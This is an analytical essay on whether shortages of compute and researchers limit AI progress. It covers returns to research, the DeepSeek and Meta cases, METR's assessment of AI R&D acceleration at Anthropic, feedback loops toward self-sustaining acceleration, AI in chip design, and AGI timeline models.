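We can calculate a return to research for AI in the same way as for chips, by dividing growth in the technology by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency as the technology. It has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that effort has tripled too, since both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. The return is therefore

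ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

Ho and Whitfill use slightly different growth rates for the years since ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With a weight of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on staff, effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, so the return on effort is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

For chips the historical return was about 5, although the rough update for recent AI chips gave only 2. The historical chip figure counts transistors, while the AI research figure counts savings in training compute. There is no reason why doubling the first should be worth as much as doubling the second, so the figures don't show that chip research is five times as rewarding.

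The two calculations also define effort differently. The chip figure divides research spending by graduates' pay, so cheaper machines don't add to effort. The AI figure counts computing operations, so effort rises when cheaper chips let the same budget buy more operations. If we measured AI effort by spending on R&D compute instead, and still assumed that efficiency triples each year, OpenAI's 1.8-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 would give a return of about 1.9. Anthropic spent about five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, which would give a return of about 0.7.

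Estimates of efficiency growth vary just as widely. At 2.5-fold a year, the return would be 0.8, and at tenfold it would be 2.1. Ho and Whitfill add that the calculation leaves out academics and other outsiders whose ideas the companies use. If the number of outsiders grew more slowly than the companies' own staff, total effort also grew more slowly, and the return is higher than calculated.

Suppose a field permanently doubles its research effort compared with what it had planned. In the model behind these returns, its technology moves ahead of the old schedule, and the lead eventually settles at the time the effort would normally have taken to double. This lead doesn't depend on the units, so it can be compared across fields. It would be about ten years for chip companies, whose effort grew by 6.7 per cent a year, and less than eight months for AI companies, which already triple their effort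 every year.

We can divide those eight months between the inputs by giving compute a weight of two-thirds and setting σ at 1. Doubling only the compute would then eventually put algorithmic efficiency about five months ahead of schedule, and doubling only the researchers about two and a half. With σ at 0.5, the gains would be about four and a half months from compute and two from researchers. These figures are only as reliable as the shares and growth rates behind them. They also leave out the larger models a company could train with more compute.

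### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta seems to offer a test of what better researchers can do for a company that already has plenty of compute. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the company to end the year with more than 1.3 million AI processors. Yet Llama 4, the model family it released in April, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version.

In June Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research group. It then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, a few of them with the enormous pay packages described earlier. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was much stronger than Llama 4, but Meta did not take the lead. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the capability index in Epoch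 AI's *Data Insights*.

The new researchers probably helped, but Meta changed several other things at the same time. Its capital expenditure rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. Wang reorganised the AI teams, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs in them. The comparison with Llama 4 also overstates the new researchers' effect, because a company tends to do better after an unusually bad result. The whole industry improved between the two releases, and Meta could learn from what others published.

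Even if the recruits deserve most of the credit, the case is weak evidence of what doubling the number of researchers would do. Meta replaced some people with others who had already helped to build better models elsewhere. It was partly paying for knowledge of its rivals' methods, which helps Meta more than the field as a whole.

Llama 4's failure, before the hiring, is more informative because Meta already had more processors than almost anyone. A large supply of compute evidently can't make up for poor decisions about how to use it.

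### DeepSeek and the limits on chip sales

American export rules come closer to the opposite test, in which a company has good researchers but can't buy all the compute it wants. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between processors. Chinese companies could buy it until the United States banned it too a year later.

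DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices. Its engineers made up for the slow connections between chips partly by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public.

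The $5.6 million figure became famous, although DeepSeek had said it excluded earlier research and trials. If V3's final run made up the same share of the total as final runs did at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute for the whole project cost roughly $25–45 million, still very little by American standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists DeepSeek's apparent ability to catch up with less training compute among the puzzles that AI researchers still debate.

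So skilled engineers can replace some compute, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero. But OpenAI's o1 had already shown that training a model to reason works, so DeepSeek probably needed fewer trials. Some companies also train their models on the answers of better models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

The rules also cut compute less sharply than their wording suggests. DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors before the ban. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips or rent better ones abroad, and Washington changed the rules several times. Smugglers also brought in chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers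 consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The Chinese companies say they lack compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

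Chinese developers have an interest in blaming the ban, since doing so excuses any shortcomings and might persuade Washington to relax the rules. But DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more credible because it was an admission of weakness made in a technical report. I think good engineers can make up for a moderate shortage of compute when they know which result to aim for. The case doesn't show how well they would do at the frontier, where they would first have to find out what works.

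### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of researchers' time and compute. In the simplest design, some teams would work as usual, some would get double the researchers, some double the compute, and some double both. The company could then compare how much each team reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard.

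This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents could replace the extra researchers, which would cost less but would measure the value of agents rather than people. Teams in one company also talk to each other, so a discovery by a well-equipped team would soon help the others and make the difference look too small.

Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and running larger studies of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in big ones. If most do, companies need fewer frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version becomes more plausible. But confirming this at the largest scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

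The cheapest option would be to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The three answers are enough to estimate the elasticity, σ. Suppose a manager expects 20 per cent more progress from doubling the researchers, 40 per cent more from doubling the compute and 80 per cent more from doubling both. If σ were 1, doubling both would multiply progress by 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68, a gain of 68 per cent. The manager expects a larger gain than that, so the inputs are complements, and the CES formula gives a σ of a little under 0.6.

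The managers would be guessing about situations most of them have never experienced, though they do decide every month which experiments to run and which to postpone. A company could easily check their answers by recording how many promising ideas are delayed for lack of processors and how many processors are idle for lack of people to use them.

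## Does the talent limit disappear when AI does the research?

A company that can't find enough researchers could run more copies of an AI system that does the same work. Each copy needs processors, so the shortage of talent would become a shortage of chips. AI already does some of the work at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one researcher in ten uses more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher, respectively. OpenAI probably pays less than its list prices to run the agents, but the agents its heaviest users need may already cost as much as another employee.

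An AI system that does research also needs processors for its experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 processors and 2,000 researchers, and each researcher's experiments keep 40 processors busy. The remaining 20,000 processors are idle because the laboratory is short of people. Then it gets an AI system that can do a researcher's whole job but takes 10 processors to run, plus the usual 40 for experiments. The laboratory can run 400 copies of the system before it runs out of processors. If engineers halve the number of processors needed to run each copy, the laboratory can still run only 444, because experiments use most of the processors.

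The talent limit also persists wherever AI can't do the work. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. Better AI could then speed it up further only by taking over some of the remaining tasks. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

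### What the companies measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index divides the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, but if Claude freed them from it completely, they would have time for about 35 per cent more of everything else (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35). The index leaves out the help Claude gives with tasks that people lead, so the total gain could be larger. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and outsiders can't check the ratings because it published only the overall shares.

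OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

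The agents also need human help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output. The agents were better at fixing problems with OpenAI's research systems, and so few researchers came to one team's technical support office hours that the team stopped holding them.

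According to a July announcement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The current share could be 5 per cent or 50, and without that figure we can't tell how much compute the agents take away from experiments.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have plenty of uses for compute. In August the company restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the decline by moving other work onto the freed processors. They probably could not have done that in a week if they had been short of experiments to run.

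It is harder to tell whether AI can choose good experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This suggests that judgement is not a permanent human advantage, although choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

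### What METR found at Anthropic

Staff surveys give much higher estimates of AI's help, but people are bad at judging this. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own software projects and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19 per cent is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) also complained in May that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

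METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data that included test results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

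METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The estimate may also exaggerate the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

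METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

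If METR is right, AI has had a surprisingly large effect on algorithms. If better software and more training compute each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and growth in training compute didn't speed up, the rate of software progress must have tripled for the total rate to double. A tripling is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers and compute are strong complements, because with a weight of two-thirds on compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise research effort by only 50 per cent.

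This contradiction has several possible explanations. Compute and researchers may replace each other more easily than assumed. AI may get more from the same chips, for example by writing faster programs, which works like extra compute. Anthropic's spending on research compute has also grown quickly, so its researchers could run more experiments. Or the acceleration may be near the bottom of METR's range. At 1.3 times overall, software progress would have risen by about 60 per cent. If AI caused only four-fifths of that increase, its contribution would be less than 50 per cent, which would fit under the ceiling.

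Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### When does the acceleration sustain itself?

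AI that speeds up research helps to produce better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of people and chips stays the same. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

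The estimated return to research is about 1, so when algorithms become twice as efficient, it takes twice as much research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

The third number is the increase in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as a proportional gain in compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

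Those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or the next improvement will take longer than the last. Each point must therefore add about 15 per cent, compounded continuously (ln 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.154). Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that time. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would then raise research effort by about half, but effort needs to double. AI would speed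 up research, but progress would slow again unless the company added people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The figure describes staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If people account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, making staff four times as productive multiplies effort by only 4^(1/3) = 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

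On the other hand, the gain per point is probably rising, since early language models were of no use to researchers. A gain exactly at the threshold would multiply productivity by about 12 over 16 points (e^(16 ÷ 6.5) = 11.7). Anthropic's staff reported about the same multiple in October, but for a newer model that is presumably more than 16 points ahead. That would put the gain per point below the threshold, though the staff's reports are very weak evidence.

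The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, the return to research is 2.1 and each point needs to add only 7 per cent, which would put the 9 per cent estimate above the threshold.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief if AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose two parts of a training process each use 50 units of compute and AI cuts one of them to 5. The total falls from 100 to 55, and further work on that part can save at most another 5. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI does best where it can check its results quickly. Such gains can be limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

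### Two conditions instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects to treating AI's ability as a single quantity. In the usual models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work it can do on a given number of chips.

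The acceleration sustains itself only if AI becomes cheaper to run and able to do more tasks, and does both fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that only people can do limit the speed of research. If those tasks make up a share h of the work, research can go at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as without AI, where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. With that value, the maximum is about 6 if people are needed for half of the work, and 2.2 if they are needed for 74 per cent, a rough estimate based on Anthropic's index.

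If AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. This is equivalent to adding a fixed number of researchers, which isn't enough to maintain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

To test the first condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to how quickly it became cheaper to run a model that reaches a given score on a science test. Together they give a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, which means efficiency rose 2.5-fold each year. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

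For capability, he needs to know how quickly the work that only people can do is shrinking. He uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The human share then shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year, and the return is

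1.16 ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input.

| Condition | Estimated return | 95 per cent interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so he warns that it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which was true in 80 per cent of the simulations. He combined estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and he calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

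The capability estimate is high but based on little data. The claim that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work comes from only 15 tasks, which took between four and 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, that share falls to about 30 per cent and the return falls to about 1.4. Real research projects last for months, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for them.

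The biggest omission in Tadepalli's model is experimental compute, because chips run only the AI researchers and not their experiments. If research effort includes experiments, as in Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 a year, the efficiency return falls to 0.92 ÷ 1.15 = 0.8, which is already too low.

If the number of chips is fixed and experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds, only the remaining third of research effort benefits from more AI researchers, and the return drops from 0.8 to about 0.27. That is probably too pessimistic, because better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers, the return would go back up to 0.8. Whether it falls that fast depends on how many experiments have to be as large as the newest models, the same uncertainty that made Whitfill and Wu's estimates differ so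 much.

### Why the two papers differ

The product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, while both of Tadepalli's returns are above 1. Much of the difference arises because they consider different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI has added to research since early 2025, a period when people still did most of the work. Tadepalli calculates the long-run result if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent pace. The loop could therefore be too weak today and become strong enough later.

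Research effort in Cunningham and colleagues' model includes experimental compute, while Tadepalli's main estimate includes only staff. For efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues look at the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli looks mostly at the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

Yet both papers put the basic return to research close to 1, so a modest error would change the answer. Both also lack the same company data, especially on how fast algorithms are improving and how research compute is split between agents and experiments.

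### AI in chip design

AI could also replace some of the engineers who design chips. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where on a chip to place large blocks, mainly memory. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

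Other specialists doubted this. A team at Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee found that older methods did as well or better. Google did not publish the team's paper. It dismissed Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system as well as it could from what Google had released. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually beat the rebuilt version. Igor Markov, who works for the design software company Synopsys, criticised Google for starting from positions that commercial software had already worked out.

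Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on other chips, had used far less compute and had stopped training too early. *Nature* attached a warning to the article in 2023 but removed the warning a year later after a review.

Google still uses AlphaChip. The company reports that the system placed 10 blocks in one of its 2023 AI processors and 25 in the 2024 model, where the wires were 6.2 per cent shorter than in layouts by human experts. This shows that AlphaChip works well enough for real products, but not whether older methods would have done as well with the same compute, which is what the critics dispute. That dispute matters less to the question of talent than it seems to, because any of these programs can save engineers time, and placement is only one step in designing a chip.

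More recent systems do a wider range of work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had adopted the change for an upcoming processor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that AI had helped shrink parts of the chip the company was developing with Broadcom, though human experts would have found the same improvements perhaps a month later. In 2026 Bill Dally of Nvidia said that redrawing the company's library of small standard circuits for a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that a program now does it overnight on one processor. He still thought AI was a long way from designing chips without people.

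A start-up called Verkor came closer in March 2026, when it reported that its agent had designed a simple processor core in 12 hours from a 219-word description. Verkor tested the design only in simulation, and the core was far less complex than an AI processor. These are mostly companies' accounts of their own successes, and none of the companies published a controlled comparison with a team of engineers.

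Much of chip design is checking for mistakes. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only 14 per cent of projects got a fully working chip from the first version they manufactured, and 75 per cent ran late. AI that finds mistakes before manufacture could therefore save more time than AI that draws circuits faster.

### What more thinking cannot shorten

Suppose a chip project takes 24 months, with 15 for design and checking, four for making the first chips, one for testing them and four for making a corrected version. If AI does the design and checking ten times as fast, the project still takes 10.5 months. If AI also catches the mistakes before the first chips are made, so that no corrected version is needed, the project takes 6.5 months, four of them spent waiting for the fab.

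The wait for a finished wafer is long because its thousand or so processing steps have to happen in order. Some take hours because heat or chemicals need that long to act. Tests of a chip's lifespan commonly run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at high temperature, and better software can't make the chip age faster.

Developing a new process node involves even more of this waiting. If engineers need 12 rounds of trials, each with three months of processing and two weeks of analysis, the work takes 42 months. Instant analysis would reduce this to 36 months. Choosing better trials would help more, since eight rounds with instant analysis would take only 24 months. Engineers already save time by testing a few steps separately and running variants side by side, but they still have to wait for the wafers.

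An experiment by the toolmaker Lam Research, published in *Nature* in 2023, shows how much AI might help with choosing trials. Engineers and computer programs competed in a simulation to develop one etching step as cheaply as possible. The best engineer spent $105,000 on virtual trials. Programs working alone rarely beat that, because they wasted trials early on. When the engineer started and a program finished, the cost fell to $52,000. Today's AI systems can draw on far more chemistry and physics than those programs could, so they might need less help at the start. But they would still lack the unwritten knowledge of fab engineers and the secret production data that TSMC, Samsung and Intel hold. AI may therefore help the leading chipmakers more than newcomers, at least at first.

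Chipmakers also use more computing power to prepare for production. In October 2025 Samsung and Nvidia announced a cluster of more than 50,000 processors for Samsung's factories, and reported that Nvidia's software had calculated the patterns on lithography masks 20 times as fast as before. Faster calculation shortens the preparation, but each wafer still spends the same time in the EUV machine.

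AI systems working as engineers could plan construction, manufacturing and repairs better, and perhaps get more wafers out of existing machines, but they can't pour concrete, polish the mirrors in ASML's machines or fix a pump. The fabs and lithography machines that limit output would still take years to build. AI could therefore relieve a shortage of chip designers long before chips stopped being scarce, and the AI systems doing the design work would also need chips to run on.

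## How do these limits change forecasts of AI development?

Most forecasters estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) a given level of AI requires, and when companies will have it. In these forecasts, a shortage of chips or researchers slows the growth of effective compute. How long this delays the date depends on whether algorithmic efficiency can keep growing when growth in training compute slows.

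The rates below are only illustrative. In the first row, the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, as it has recently, and efficiency triples each year.

| | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 3.3 | 3 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Compute slows, efficiency holds | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
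| Efficiency slows with compute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.5 |

The second row applies if researchers can produce the efficiency gains with little compute, and there the chip shortage delays progress by about a year and a half. The third row applies if the gains depend on experiments, and the same shortage then causes a delay of about five and a half years.

OpenAI's budget suggests a case closer to the third row. Suppose compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and staff one-third, the return to research is 1, compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and staff doubles every year. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 1.5^(2/3) × 2^(1/3) = 1.65 a year, and a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute takes about seven and a half years.

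### Davidson's model and GATE

Many later models build on a 2023 report that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His best guess was that training an AI that could do practically all cognitive tasks, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

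Davidson first estimated how long the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take without any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first, because companies could devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year once that share could rise no further. At an average rate between the two, the increase would take eight years.

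A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years. Letting AI do part of the research on software and chips cut it to five, and the median was about three years when Davidson varied all the assumptions in simulations. In his model, chip supply slows progress, and AI systems that do research make up for much of the loss but not all of it, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the rest of the work.

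His report's median date for AGI was 2043. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an updated version of his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Compute and algorithms have improved faster since his report than he expected, which was enough to bring the forecast forward by about a decade.

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, adds investors who decide how much to spend on compute based on what they expect to earn. The AI Futures Project reports that the model predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Both GATE and Davidson's model divide research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, and include experimental compute as an input.

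Capital is hardly a limit in GATE. In what Epoch AI calls an early result, investment in compute could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. That would be more than $10 trillion a year, and chipmakers could not quickly turn that much money into chips. GATE allows for this through adjustment costs, which make a rapid expansion more expensive than a gradual one. If fabs and lithography machines take longer to build than these costs imply, the date of 2034 is too early.

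### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced the model behind it that December. The old model, with median settings, predicted that an AI able to outperform a leading company's entire programming staff would arrive in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031.

Input limits accounted for about two of the five years. The group lowered its forecast of how fast the leading company's compute and staff would grow, which added roughly a year. It also counted experimental compute as an input to research, whereas the old model had counted only labour, and this added about another year. Two more years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research, and the remaining year came from changes to other settings.

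The new model divides research talent into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste continues to help because the company learns more from each experiment. In the median case, improving taste alone would not produce a self-sustaining acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before.

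AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again revised forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that the length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed; they had not become more optimistic about chips.

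A later update moved the dates only slightly. In it, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project notes that the model's figures for compute and staff had not changed since December 2025 and that he had come to expect more investment in AI. The model's assumptions about chip supply are therefore nearly a year old.

Other modeling assumptions affect forecasts at least as much as these limits do. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, his forecast for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. That shift is larger than the combined effect of slower input growth and experimental compute in the December revision.

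METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified model with deliberately conservative assumptions. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research by late 2032. But this date holds only if compute and algorithms continue to improve at current rates, and it is doubtful that compute can.

### Three feedback loops

In 2025 Forethought described three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and the machines inside them.

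The software loop has the shortest delay, from weeks to several months. A better algorithm is of no use until a company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in 2026, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its results.

For chip technology, the delay depends on whether the new design needs a new manufacturing process. In the earlier example, a design on an existing process still took six and a half months with AI engineers. A new process takes five to seven years today. For chip production, the delay is the two to three years it takes to build a fab, or longer if toolmakers have to expand first.

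AI will probably speed up software progress first, since that requires no new factories. If better software keeps producing AI that can improve the software further, AI could improve enormously while running on existing chips, before a fab produces the first chip designed by AI. TSMC's plans for 2029 would then matter little, and governments would have months to react. If this loop stalls, further progress would have to wait for new chips. It would come in steps that take months or years, which could give rivals time to catch up.

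The loops can also reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to a company that spends its revenue from better AI on more compute, and find that the strengths of the loops add up. They estimate the strength of the software loop at about 0.56, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining. If loops that run through revenue and compute contributed another 0.44, their combined strength would reach the threshold, though none could reach it alone. This acceleration would be much slower than one through software alone, because each round would include ordering and installing chips. The calculation also assumes that investment in compute can grow in proportion to output, which is doubtful while machines are scarce.

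The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated chip design and production, so the project's members use their judgement to adjust for these. Largely for this reason, in December 2025 Lifland raised from 43 to 60 per cent his probability that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything) would follow within three years of an automated coder. Halstead thinks that including chip research would make the later stages quite unlikely to take more than five years. Both treat the feedback loops through chip design and production as slow but strong enough to restart progress if the software feedback loop stalls.

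### Why compute growth may slow before 2030

Money is one limit on how long AI companies can keep expanding their compute at the current pace. Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year and reached a yearly rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, around 8 per cent of current American GDP. Revenue would have to grow about as fast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading companies' revenue continued to grow about fourfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. One of these trends has to slow unless AI transforms the economy within a few years.

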